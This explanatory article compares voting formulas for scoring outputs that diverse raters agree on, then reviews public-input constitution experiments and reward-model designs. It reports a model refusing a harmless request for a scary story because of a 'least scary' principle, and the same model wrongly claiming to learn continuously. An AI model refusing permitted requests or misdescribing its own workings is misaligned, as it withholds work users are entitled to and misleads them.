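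- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which rater cast which set of votes.
- **Homogeneity:** replacing every rater with the same number of identical copies leaves the score unchanged.

Anonymity and homogeneity are hard to object to. Additivity is more restrictive, because it excludes clustering and any other method that forms groups from all the items together. Someone who believes that the raters belong to a few camps has little reason to accept additivity.

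Additivity also gives every item equal weight. If a dataset contains ten rewordings of one answer, the split it causes counts ten times. Off-topic outputs count as much as serious ones. Blair and colleagues suggest that people or a language model could give platitudes and irrelevant items less weight. If everyone approves an output, one of its two groups is empty and the worst-group score is undefined, so a developer has to skip that split.

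### Pairwise disagreement

One of the two formulas that Blair and colleagues recommend for $b$ is called pairwise disagreement. For groups with shares $w$ and $1-w$ of the raters, and approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

$$b_{\text{PD}} = 4\,w(1-w)\,p_1 p_2$$

This formula multiplies the Polis product by a factor for group size. The factor is 1 for two equal groups, 0.84 for groups of 70% and 30%, and 0.19 for groups of 95% and 5%, so lopsided splits have little influence on the average. If 60 people approve an item and the groups have 70 and 30 members, the item scores 0.36 with 30 approvers in each group and 0.30 with 42 in the larger group and 18 in the smaller. GAC ranks these two cases in the same order. An item with 30 approvers in each group also scores 0.36 when the groups have 50 members each.

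Blair and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms. The first is that last property, that the score depends only on the number of approvers in each group, regardless of where everyone else is placed. The second requires the same ranking as Polis whenever the group sizes are fixed. The third requires that, for items with equal approval rates in both groups, halving both rates divides the score by four, as it does with the product. Pairwise disagreement is the only formula that satisfies all three, up to a constant factor.

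They also derive the formula without reference to Polis. In this version, an item that only one group approves scores 0. Moving an approval from the group with more approvers to the group with fewer raises the score in proportion to the gap between them. The axioms about equal approval rates and non-approvers are unchanged.

After averaging over the splits, the score has a simple interpretation. Let $d_{ij}$ be the share of all items on which raters $i$ and $j$ voted differently, and let $n$ be the number of raters. Then

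$$B_{\text{PD}}(x) = \frac{4}{n^2} \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j \text{ who approve } x} d_{ij}$$

(Blair and colleagues leave out a constant factor here, which doesn't affect rankings.) An item scores well if many pairs of people who disagree about much else both approve it. This is close to the everyday meaning of bridging, and the developer doesn't have to sort people into groups.

The number of pairs of approvers grows with the square of the number of approvers, so the score is proportional to the approval rate squared times the average disagreement among approvers. Popularity can therefore outweigh diversity. An item with 40% approval beats one with 30% unless average disagreement is at least 78% higher among the less popular item's approvers. Blair and colleagues also describe a harmonic version, which gives diversity more weight by dividing by the approval rate within each split.

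### The p-means

Their other recommendation is a family of formulas called $p$-means, for those who prefer proportionality. (This $p$ is a setting that the developer chooses, not an approval rate.)

$$b_{p} = \left(w\,p_1^{\,p} + (1-w)\,p_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ the formula gives the overall approval rate, regardless of how approvers are distributed between the groups. As $p$ falls, the group with the lower rate counts for more. As $p$ approaches $-\infty$, only that group counts, and the formula becomes the worst-group score. At $p = 0$ it is a geometric mean weighted by group size. The root of GAC is also a geometric mean, but it weights every group equally.

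With groups of 70 and 30, the proportional split has 60% approval in both groups and scores 0.60 at every value of $p$. The split with 30 approvers in each group scores 0.60 at $p = 1$, 0.55 at $p = 0$, 0.52 at $p = -1$ and 0.43 at $p = -\infty$. A developer can choose how heavily to penalise uneven support by setting $p$.

Three axioms define this family. First, the score has to come from transforming each group's approval rate, averaging the results weighted by group size, and transforming back. Second, multiplying both rates by some number has to multiply the score by the same number. Third, for a fixed number of approvers, equal rates have to score highest. These axioms don't determine the value of $p$. To get the worst-group score, Blair and colleagues require the same ranking as Remesh, and also require that an item with the same approval rate in both groups have that rate as its score.

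### What the formulas select on real votes

Blair and colleagues compared GAC, pairwise disagreement and the $p$-mean (with $p = -\infty$) on approval ballots from two French presidential elections. Voters marked every candidate they approved of, so no votes were missing. The 2002 data covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data covered 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. The table shows the five candidates who did best on the $p$-mean each year, with the most widely approved first.

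| Candidate | Rank by GAC | Rank by $p$-mean | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2002** | | | | |
| Jospin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| Chirac | 5 | 4 | 2 | 36% |
| Bayrou | 2 | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Chevènement | 1 | 1 | 4 | 30% |
| Mamère | 6 | 5 | 5 | 29% |
| **2007** | | | | |
| Bayrou | 11 | 1 | 1 | 47% |
| Laguiller | 1 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| Royal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 41% |
| Besancenot | 3 | 4 | 4 | 22% |
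| Voynet | 4 | 5 | 5 | 16% |

The formulas gave fairly similar results in 2002. In 2007, GAC ranked the centrist François Bayrou 11th out of 12, even though he had the highest approval rate in the table and came first on both other scores. It put Arlette Laguiller first, whose support was concentrated in one part of the electorate. (Laguiller, a Trotskyist, won little more than 1% of the actual vote, so her 43% may come from a labelling error in the data. That would not explain Bayrou's rank.)

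Blair and colleagues blame the way the clustering divided the voters. A likely mechanism is that GAC uses the same votes to form the groups and to score the item. Voters split almost evenly on Bayrou, so his column of votes had nearly the largest possible influence on the map. If one of the resulting groups consists mainly of people who did not approve of him, his approval rate in that group is close to zero, and so is the product of his approval rates across groups. A developer could test for this by leaving out an item's own votes when forming the groups used to score it. The problem should also shrink as the number of items grows. There were only 12 candidates here, and Small and colleagues designed Polis for tens of statements or more.

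On these data, pairwise disagreement adds little to a simple count of approvals. Its top five in 2002 are in order of approval, and in 2007 the only exception is that Royal is ahead of Laguiller. The $p$-mean departs further from that order, at least in 2002, when it put Chevènement ahead of three candidates with higher approval.

To judge the winners, Blair and colleagues plotted each candidate's approval rate against the average disagreement among that candidate's approvers. In 2007, Bayrou beat Laguiller on both measures, which is good evidence against GAC's choice of Laguiller. The plot can't test pairwise disagreement in the same way, because that score rises with both measures and its winner can therefore never lose on both.

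The three scores agreed much more closely on three smaller sets of complete ballots, each with between 60 and 82 voters. Two sets came from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a vote to choose a tutorial at the Czech Technical University. All three scores gave the same winner in two of the sets. In the third, GAC ranked an item with 51% approval above one that had 60% approval and more diverse approvers.

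A Polis consultation on Seattle's $15 minimum wage gives some idea of what each formula selects, although most of its votes are missing. Pairwise disagreement selected a statement that the policy was a good if imperfect start on income inequality, with 72% approval. The $p$-mean selected a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage, with 63%. GAC selected a concern that higher prices would make customers spend less, with 59%. One consultation can't show which formula is best, but the most popular of these three statements is also the vaguest. When Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the French data, GAC's rankings changed more than those from their own scores.

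### The Community Notes model

Community Notes has no groups and no splits. Its contributors rate notes on posts as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm codes as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings through this equation:

$$\hat r_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + f_i\, g_j$$

The predicted rating $\hat r_{ij}$ of note $j$ by rater $i$ is the sum of four parts. The constant $\mu$ is the general level of the ratings. The rater's intercept $a_i$ is high for people who find most notes helpful. The product $f_i g_j$ represents viewpoint, and is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept $b_j$ is what remains after the other three parts, and is used as the bridging score. This technique is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a large table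 of ratings with a few numbers per row and column.

Nobody tells the algorithm who is on the left or the right. It chooses all the numbers together so as to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{observed } i,j} (r_{ij} - \hat r_{ij})^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\left(\mu^2 + \sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_j b_j^2\right) + \lambda_2\left(\sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_j g_j^2\right)$$

The sum covers only ratings that people gave, so empty cells don't need to be filled. The other terms penalise large values. According to *Community Notes by X*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, the penalty $\lambda_1$ on the intercepts is much heavier than $\lambda_2$. The algorithm therefore explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high intercept only if people rate it more favourably than their viewpoints would predict. The intercept of a note with few ratings stays near zero. In GAC, by contrast, a group that has not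 voted counts as half in favour.

X shows a note to the public when its intercept reaches about 0.4, subject to many other rules, including a limit on how far the note may lean to either side.

That limit is important because the intercept alone is weaker protection than it seems. If the model places two opposed groups at +1 and −1 on the viewpoint scale, then, ignoring the penalties and rater intercepts, an item's level, $\mu + b_j$, is halfway between the two groups' approval rates. An output that one group unanimously approves and the other unanimously rejects gets 0.5, as does an output with 50% approval in both groups. GAC would give the first 0 and the second 0.25. Konya and colleagues dealt with this by selecting statements close to a target that had a high intercept and a viewpoint factor of zero.

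The result also depends on where zero lies on the scale. If zero is the average rater's position, a group of 70 raters might be at +0.6 and a group of 30 at −1.4. The level is then 0.7 times the larger group's approval rate plus 0.3 times the smaller group's, which equals overall approval. Konya and colleagues describe the note intercept as independent of side, but this holds only if the fitted scale is balanced between the sides. A developer should check where the main groups of raters fall on the scale.

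*Community Notes by X* describes a version of the model with a single viewpoint dimension, which on X turned out to run roughly from left to right. Raters of language model outputs may not divide along one dominant dimension. The model can use more dimensions, but developers then have to estimate more parameters from the same ratings. Developers can also train language models on Community Notes ratings, which avoids recruiting raters, but those ratings reflect X's political divide.

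### Is GAC ad hoc?

The case against GAC is that its creators chose the product because it is convenient and high in the right circumstances, not because anything requires it. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) add that Polis and Remesh protect only the groups they start from, so a minority that the clustering misses gets no protection. They want guarantees for every possible coalition of voters, and note that methods like the Community Notes algorithm also lack formal guarantees.

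The product of the groups' approval rates estimates the chance that randomly chosen members, one from each group, would all approve, so it is less arbitrary than it may seem. Anyone who has the groups and the votes can also recompute a score with a calculator, which matters if a developer has to justify a model's behaviour to the people who rated it.

The alternatives also involve arbitrary choices. One derivation of pairwise disagreement takes Polis's ranking as an axiom, so it can't be an independent argument against the product. The other derivation relies on the rule that halving equal approval rates divides the score by four. Blair and colleagues concede that dividing it by two would be equally natural, and that this leads to the harmonic version instead. The axioms narrow the choice of formula and show what a developer accepts with each one, but they don't determine which to use.

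This criticism applies more to GAC's clustering than to its product. A GAC score depends on a minimum number of votes, estimates for missing votes, a two-dimensional map and a limit of five groups, and changing any of these could change the groups. Pairwise disagreement needs none of them when the votes are complete. It can be described in one sentence, so it is simpler than GAC if the clustering counts as part of the method.

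### Matching the formula to the task

The worst-group score is the best choice when the important groups are known beforehand and each has enough raters. A company that must avoid releasing answers that users in any one country reject could group raters by country and treat the score as a guaranteed minimum level of approval in every country. It should keep the groups few and large, and require a minimum number of votes from each.

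Group-aware consensus (GAC) makes sense for a developer who already runs Polis or wants results comparable with past consultations, particularly for a short list of principles where people can inspect the groups. To compare scores across batches with different numbers of groups, the developer needs to take the nth root of each score, where n is the number of groups in that batch.

When the relevant groups are unknown, or raters divide differently on different subjects, averaging over splits is safer than relying on one clustering. The $p$-mean at $p = -\infty$ is stricter and suits a developer who wants outputs that every side accepts. Pairwise disagreement suits a developer who also wants popular outputs to win, but it is worth checking whether its ranking differs from that of plain approval. Both take a lot of computation when there are many items. Scoring all 66,000 outputs in the InstructGPT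 example against one another would take about 4.4 billion splits, so a developer would have to sample them.

The Community Notes model suits a very large, mostly empty vote matrix in which raters divide mainly along one line. It is the hardest of these methods to explain to raters, and new ratings can shift every score, so any fixed threshold needs regular checking.

An undecided developer can compute several scores on the same votes and read the outputs whose ranks differ substantially. If there are only a few, the choice of formula hardly matters for that dataset. Otherwise, these outputs show which kinds of answer each formula would reinforce.

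## Training on principles chosen by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let members of the public choose a language model's principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They selected the answers with the highest GAC, which is the product of the opinion groups' approval rates, and trained a model on them with the Constitutional AI method. They believe it was the first language model trained on principles that the public had supplied collectively.

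### Collecting statements and votes

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with the company's tools. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following the subject.

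The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable rule looks like. Participants then voted on one another's statements. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own, which standard Polis does not require, and this reduced duplicates and nonsense. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but that figure matches the number of votes per submitted statement.)

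Moderation cut the 1,127 statements participants had written to 275, removing far more than GAC did later. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and those too badly phrased to understand. They reworded statements where they could, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." They counted a statement as irrelevant if no constitution could put it into effect, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

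Polis's standard method divided the participants into two opinion groups. The published chart shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other, a total of 92 more than the number of participants, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The votes would fill at most 14% of a matrix with a row for each of the 1,002 participants and a column for each of the 275 statements.

Most statements were popular, with a mean GAC of 0.64, a median of 0.70 and a range of 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity, and the median statement scored 0.25.

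### From votes to a constitution

The researchers chose how many public statements to include by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because no particular GAC score marks where a statement deserves to become a principle. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then added public statements, from the highest GAC down, until those also contained 95 ideas. Two people independently split the statements into ideas and then settled their differences.

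The last statements included had a GAC of about 0.723, which corresponds to 85% approval in both groups, or to 100% in one and 72% in the other. Huang and colleagues chose this length because they were reusing Anthropic's training algorithms unchanged and wanted the public constitution to be comparable to Anthropic's. That is a sensible reason for an experiment, but it is unrelated to the public's views. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 120 ideas, more statements would have become principles with the same votes.

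The cut-off GAC score of 0.723 was also close to the median. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. For a statement with 85% approval in each group, sampling error alone gives the GAC score a margin of about ±0.1, so some statements near the cut-off will have been included or excluded by chance.

Three people then merged statements that expressed the same idea. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each comparison, so an idea that appears five times carries five times the weight. Ten statements about objectivity and bias became four. The merging was incomplete, since five of the final 75 principles are still explicitly about honesty or truthfulness. It also produced wordings that nobody had voted on, so these have no GAC score of their own.

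Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction to the AI judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful without agreeing that it should always give the most respectful answer available. Another principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the principles chosen by vote refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's own principles told one. People who wanted a chatbot not to be scary probably did not also want it to refuse requests for ghost stories.

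Huang and colleagues think their 21 seed statements probably did not materially affect the result, because there were 275 statements in the end. But nine of the seeds are recognisable in the final constitution, some merged with statements from participants. Participants approved these nine, so they belong there under the rules of the process. They might not have been there if the researchers had started with other examples.

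The researchers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, and almost none of their content made it into the final constitution. It has no clear counterpart to the seeds on marginalised communities, historical injustice, free speech, democracy or non-Western perspectives. Two opposed seeds, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, both failed because neither won agreement across the groups. A bridging score is supposed to filter out such statements. But users will still ask the model about free speech, and if the constitution omits the subject, the model's answer will depend on the judge's other principles and the judge's own training.

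Some of the statements that passed are so general that they exclude very little. Under the constitution, for example, the judge is to choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". Nearly everyone can agree to such a principle because each person can read their own standard into it.

### Drawing principles in proportion to GAC

Huang and colleagues mention an alternative that they did not try. Instead of setting a cut-off, a developer could keep all 275 statements and draw them during training with a probability that depends on GAC. Let $q_s(A \succ B)$ be the judge's probability that answer A is better than answer B under principle $s$. The average training target for the pair is then

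$$t(A \succ B) = \sum_s w_s\, q_s(A \succ B), \qquad w_s = \frac{\text{GAC}(s)}{\sum_{s'} \text{GAC}(s')}$$

In the constitution that they did use, every principle has the same weight, 1/75.

Weighting removes the arbitrary cut-off, so a statement at 0.72 counts almost as much as one at 0.73. It also gives the developer a rule for conflicts between principles. Suppose a user asks for a scary story. The judge gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 under "least scary" (GAC 0.75) and 0.1 under "as helpful as possible" (GAC 0.95). With equal weights, the target for the refusal is 0.5, which favours neither response. With GAC weights, it is 0.45, which slightly favours telling the story.

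The tilt is small because GAC scores differ so little among popular statements. The top statement, at 0.96, would come up only 1.4 times as often as the median one. At least a quarter of all draws would still go to statements that the cut-off excluded, because fewer than half of the 275 statements passed it and none scored above 0.96. The excluded statements include the two opposed seeds about liberty and the common good, which would push the model in opposite directions from one comparison to the next. They also include one with a GAC of 0.04, the score a statement would get if only 20% of each group supported it.

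A developer could keep only the statements with majority support in every group, then weight them by a power of GAC. With the fourth power, the top statement would come up 3.5 times as often as one with a GAC of 0.70. The choice of power would be as arbitrary as a cut-off, but its effects would be more gradual.

GAC is an odd basis for deciding how often to apply a principle, because it estimates how widely people accept the principle, which may have little to do with how much it matters to them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all principles equally even though some are probably more important to people than others. A principle's popularity is also unrelated to its relevance to a given pair of answers. The principle about people with disabilities has no bearing on most pairs, however high its GAC, and in those cases the judge's verdict is mostly noise. Developers could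 get more meaningful weights by asking raters how important each principle is and having the judge skip principles that don't apply.

### How the trained model differed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the 75 principles chosen by vote, and the "Standard" model used the 58 principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Both were trained with the same random seeds, prompts and human feedback on helpfulness. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size, to check that the training had worked.

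The two constitutions share about half of their concepts, by the researchers' count. The Public constitution places more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and tends to describe behaviour to encourage rather than avoid.

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (language understanding and knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
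| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The first two rows show that the change of constitution did not damage the model's abilities. The Elo scores come from raters who talked to two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn, with 500 comparisons per pair of models. The 2-point gap in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The 22-point gap in harmlessness favours the Standard model, and Huang and colleagues call it only just significant. (Their table labels this row "Harmfulness", but their text treats a higher score as better.) On the usual Elo scale, 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters would hardly notice the difference. Still, the abstract slightly overstates the Public model's result by describing the two models as equivalent on this measure.

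The Public model's clearest advantage was on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). The benchmark's questions about people don't include enough information to answer them, and its score measures how often the model relies on a stereotype instead. The Public model scored lower for bias than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions, and lower than Claude Instant 1.2 on six. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the Public constitution's principle on that subject.

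The nine results are not fully independent, because they all come from one pair of models. If one training run happened to make the Public model more cautious, that could lower all nine scores together. OpinionQA, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different political groups, shows some sign of such caution. The Public model matched every group, from very conservative to very liberal, less well than the Standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. A model that often declines to give opinions would also do well on questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The relative standing of the political groups did not measurably change, so training on the public's principles did not move the model toward one political side.

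Refusals did not increase on every prompt. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples show what effects the constitutions can have, but not how often they occur.

### What remains unknown about GAC's contribution

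The experiment does not establish that the Public model followed its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to measure this. Their closest evidence is how the models responded to prompts about individual principles, but agreeing with a rule in conversation is weak evidence of following it. When they quoted the rule against giving information without high confidence, the Public model agreed with it, while the Standard model replied that it did not have principles in that sense.

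In another of their examples, though, the Standard model did better. Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning. The Standard model correctly explained that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new information. Huang and colleagues connect the Public model's answer to the principle "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". But the answer violates several other principles in the constitution about accuracy. The researchers had included each principle independently of the rest and left the trade-offs to the model. They write that such trade-offs need much more human input.

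The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the bridging score. The two constitutions differ in authorship, number of principles, tone and subject matter, and any of these could have lowered the BBQ scores. Measuring what GAC added would have required a third model, trained on the statements with the highest overall approval, but nobody trained one.

The two selection rules can disagree even on popular statements. If the groups are split about 65 to 35, as in the published chart, a statement with 95% approval in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has 86% approval overall and a GAC of 0.67, which is below the cut-off. A statement with 84% approval in the larger group and 87% in the smaller has 85% overall and a GAC of 0.73, so it passes. A majority rule would rank the first statement above the second.

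How often this happened is unclear, but the low polarisation suggests it was uncommon. If most statements had similar support in both groups, GAC and plain approval would produce nearly the same constitution, and the resulting models would be hard to tell apart. The researchers published the votes and the code, so anyone can compare the two constitutions without training a model. A developer planning a similar exercise should make this comparison before paying for two training runs.

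### Objectives from the public, rules from experts

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) addresses the vagueness of principles chosen by vote. It quotes one from the Public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", and argues that the AI judge has to make a value judgement to apply it.

More precise rules would fix this, but the public may not be able to judge them. Konya and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is rating a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive and prefers the replies she predicts will help. She has no medical training, so her predictions may be wrong, and she may disagree with people who want the same outcome. Konya and colleagues propose asking the public only what a model should achieve, and asking experts which behaviour would achieve it.

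They tested this on three kinds of mental health question, which ranged from requests for information to high-risk situations. The process for writing the objectives had four steps:

1. About 300 Americans discussed the subject on Remesh. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the highest worst-group scores.
2. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in two hours of workshops.
3. About 300 members of the public voted on the revised objectives.
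4. The researchers kept those with more than 75% approval overall and more than 66% in every group.

The groups were defined by demographics and attitudes, including age, religion, education, political party and excitement about AI. The final sets of objectives had between 96% and 98% support overall, and at least 92% in the least supportive group. An earlier process by some of the same researchers had produced a policy on mental health with 76% support. They suspect that support rose because the new method separated values from predictions, but they did not run the two methods side by side. Broad objectives would attract more support than a detailed policy whichever method was used.

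The experts then produced between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question, with help from GPT-4. Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. The weight $w_r$ of a rule is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. Weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35. To score an answer, another language model, GPT-4o, rates how well the answer follows each applicable rule, giving a value $a_r$ from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The score is the weighted average:

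$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, a_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

An answer that follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. This method applies all the relevant rules to every answer, rather than drawing principles at random as Constitutional AI does, and uses the weights to resolve conflicts between rules according to the experts' expectations.

To check the scores, mental health experts rated 65 answers for how well they served the objectives. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with the scores. When one answer served the objectives and another worked against them, the score ranked the first higher about 96% of the time. This is promising for a first attempt, but 65 answers across three domains is a small test, and it compares the score with expert opinion rather than patient outcomes. Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the score,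 so nobody knows how accurate it would remain once a model had learned to maximise it.

Mental health also suits the method unusually well, because there are recognised experts and most people want the same outcomes. The dispute over a car-free city centre has neither advantage. If people disagree about whether cleaner air is worth longer journeys, the objectives will fail the 66% test, and traffic experts can't resolve that disagreement.

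For a developer choosing between the two methods, the main difference is who interprets the broad guidance and when. In Collective Constitutional AI, an AI judge interprets broad principles each time it compares two responses. In Chain of Alignment, experts interpret broad objectives once, by writing rules that anyone can read and object to. This makes Chain of Alignment easier to audit, but it requires a new set of rules for every subject.

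### Public input in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic did not choose its current constitution by vote. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), published in January 2026, names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and also lists "several Claude models" as authors. Anthropic sought feedback from external experts and earlier versions of Claude while writing it. The acknowledgements name fifteen external contributors, two of them Catholic clergy (Willison, 2026).

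Anthropic has also replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanation of the reasons behind them, because it expects a model that understands the reasons to handle new situations better. Claude uses the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. A Polis-style process is harder to apply to this text, because participants can vote on 275 separate sentences but not on an argument that runs for dozens of pages and whose parts depend on each other. They could still vote on the conclusions, such as which value should come first in a conflict, and leave the explanations to the authors.

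In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) objects to how Anthropic made the document. He points out that it does not mention the 2023 experiment and argues that it uses none of the experiment's lessons. In his view, the experiment proved that public participation is feasible and in some respects gives better results. He also argues that a carefully written corporate text is no substitute for democratic authority. He is right about feasibility, but his claim about better results is weaker, because the lower bias scores may have come from the wording of a few principles that a company could have written itself. His argument about authority does not depend on how the two models behaved.

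Anthropic has since consulted more widely, without handing over any decisions. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes may inform the constitution. The company also interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, in 159 countries according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Interviews on that scale can reveal concerns that no one at the company had thought of, but they don't produce a vote matrix, so they can't show which proposals people with opposing views would all accept.

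OpenAI has worked in the other direction, from judgements of outputs to written rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

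OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one version of the process, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes. In the other, a language model proposed them and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

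Because participants saw actual responses, they did not have to guess how a model would interpret a rule, unlike participants in the 2023 experiment. But OpenAI did not check the proposed rules with them, so it can't be sure it understood their views correctly. The study focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

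The published account does not mention opinion groups or a bridging score, and an average does not show whether one group disagreed much more than the rest. If three quarters of the participants agreed with the Model Spec 90% of the time and the remaining quarter only 50% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI has released the data, so other researchers can look for such a group.

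## Turning votes on model outputs into rewards

OpenAI's participants judged actual responses, but the company used their judgements to edit written rules. A more direct design has no rules in between. Raters vote on a model's outputs as Polis participants vote on statements, and each output's bridging score becomes the training target. As of late 2026 there seems to be no published study that trained a language model on the GAC scores of its own outputs. The steps are all standard, however, and several projects have built parts of the design:

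1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. Raters vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the answers. They have to share enough answers for a clustering algorithm to find opinion groups.
3. The developer calculates the GAC of each answer from the votes in each group.
4. A reward model learns to predict the scores, because reinforcement learning will produce new answers that nobody has voted on.
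5. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high predicted scores more likely.

Raters need to know what "agree" means, because they can reject an answer's conclusion and still think it deals with the prompt fairly. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate agreement and quality separately. A developer who collects only one vote from each rater per answer should ask every rater the same question, such as "Is this an acceptable answer to the prompt?"

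In step 4, the developer can turn the scores into preference pairs, fit the reward model to the scores themselves, or predict each group's approval and combine the predictions.

### Preference pairs

For each prompt, the developer ranks the answers by GAC and treats the higher-scoring answer in every pair as the preferred one, so four answers give six pairs. In the earlier example with ten raters, output Q scored 0.333 and output P scored 0.178, so Q would be preferred if both responded to the same prompt. Existing code for Bradley-Terry reward models or DPO can use these pairs unchanged. Because each pair belongs to one prompt, its preference isn't affected if another batch of feedback had more groups and therefore lower scores.

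Training on pairs rewards consistent wins, even tiny ones, because a pair records which answer won but not by how much. If answers with a summary always beat answers without one, but by only 0.02 in GAC, the reward model will learn a very large gap between them. If polite answers beat blunt ones by 0.5 in six cases out of ten and lose by 0.1 in the other four, politeness raises GAC by 0.26 on average, yet the fitted gap is only ln(6/4), or 0.41.

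Narrow wins are also often noise. One more approval of P from group B would have reversed the order of P and Q. Bakker and colleagues made their pairs from ratings on a seven-point scale and dropped every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. Training was faster and the reward model was more accurate, even on a test set that included pairs with one-point differences.

A developer can keep the size of the gap by using a fraction as the target:

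$$t(Q \succ P) = \frac{\text{GAC}(Q)}{\text{GAC}(Q) + \text{GAC}(P)} = \frac{0.333}{0.333 + 0.178} = 0.65$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matches these targets exactly has learned the logarithm of GAC, plus a constant for each prompt.

### Regression on the score

The reward model can also learn the scores directly. If $s_y$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $n_y$ is the number of votes behind it, training minimises

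$$\sum_{y} n_y \left( r(x,y) - s_y \right)^2$$

The weight $n_y$ gives well-tested scores more influence. The target can be GAC or its logarithm. An error of 0.05 in GAC counts the same at 0.9 as at 0.1 if the target is GAC, but counts for much more at 0.1 if the target is the logarithm.

Regression preserves the size of the gaps between answers' scores, but much of what the reward model learns from it may be useless for training. Answers about abortion might score between 0.1 and 0.3, and answers about cooking pasta between 0.8 and 0.95. A reward model could then achieve a low overall error by recognising controversial prompts, without being able to rank two answers to any of them. Reinforcement learning depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare, since adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the ideal result. The developer can subtract each prompt's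 average score from the targets and should test the reward model on how well it ranks answers to the same prompt.

This form also needs scores on a common scale. If batches have different numbers of groups, the developer has to take the root described earlier before mixing them.

### Separate predictions for each group

In the third form, the reward model has one output per opinion group. The output for group $g$ estimates $p_g(x,y)$, the probability that a member of that group approves answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each individual vote trains only the output for the voter's group. If the developer follows Polis, a pass counts as a vote without approval. The combined reward is the product of the estimates, or the sum of their logarithms.

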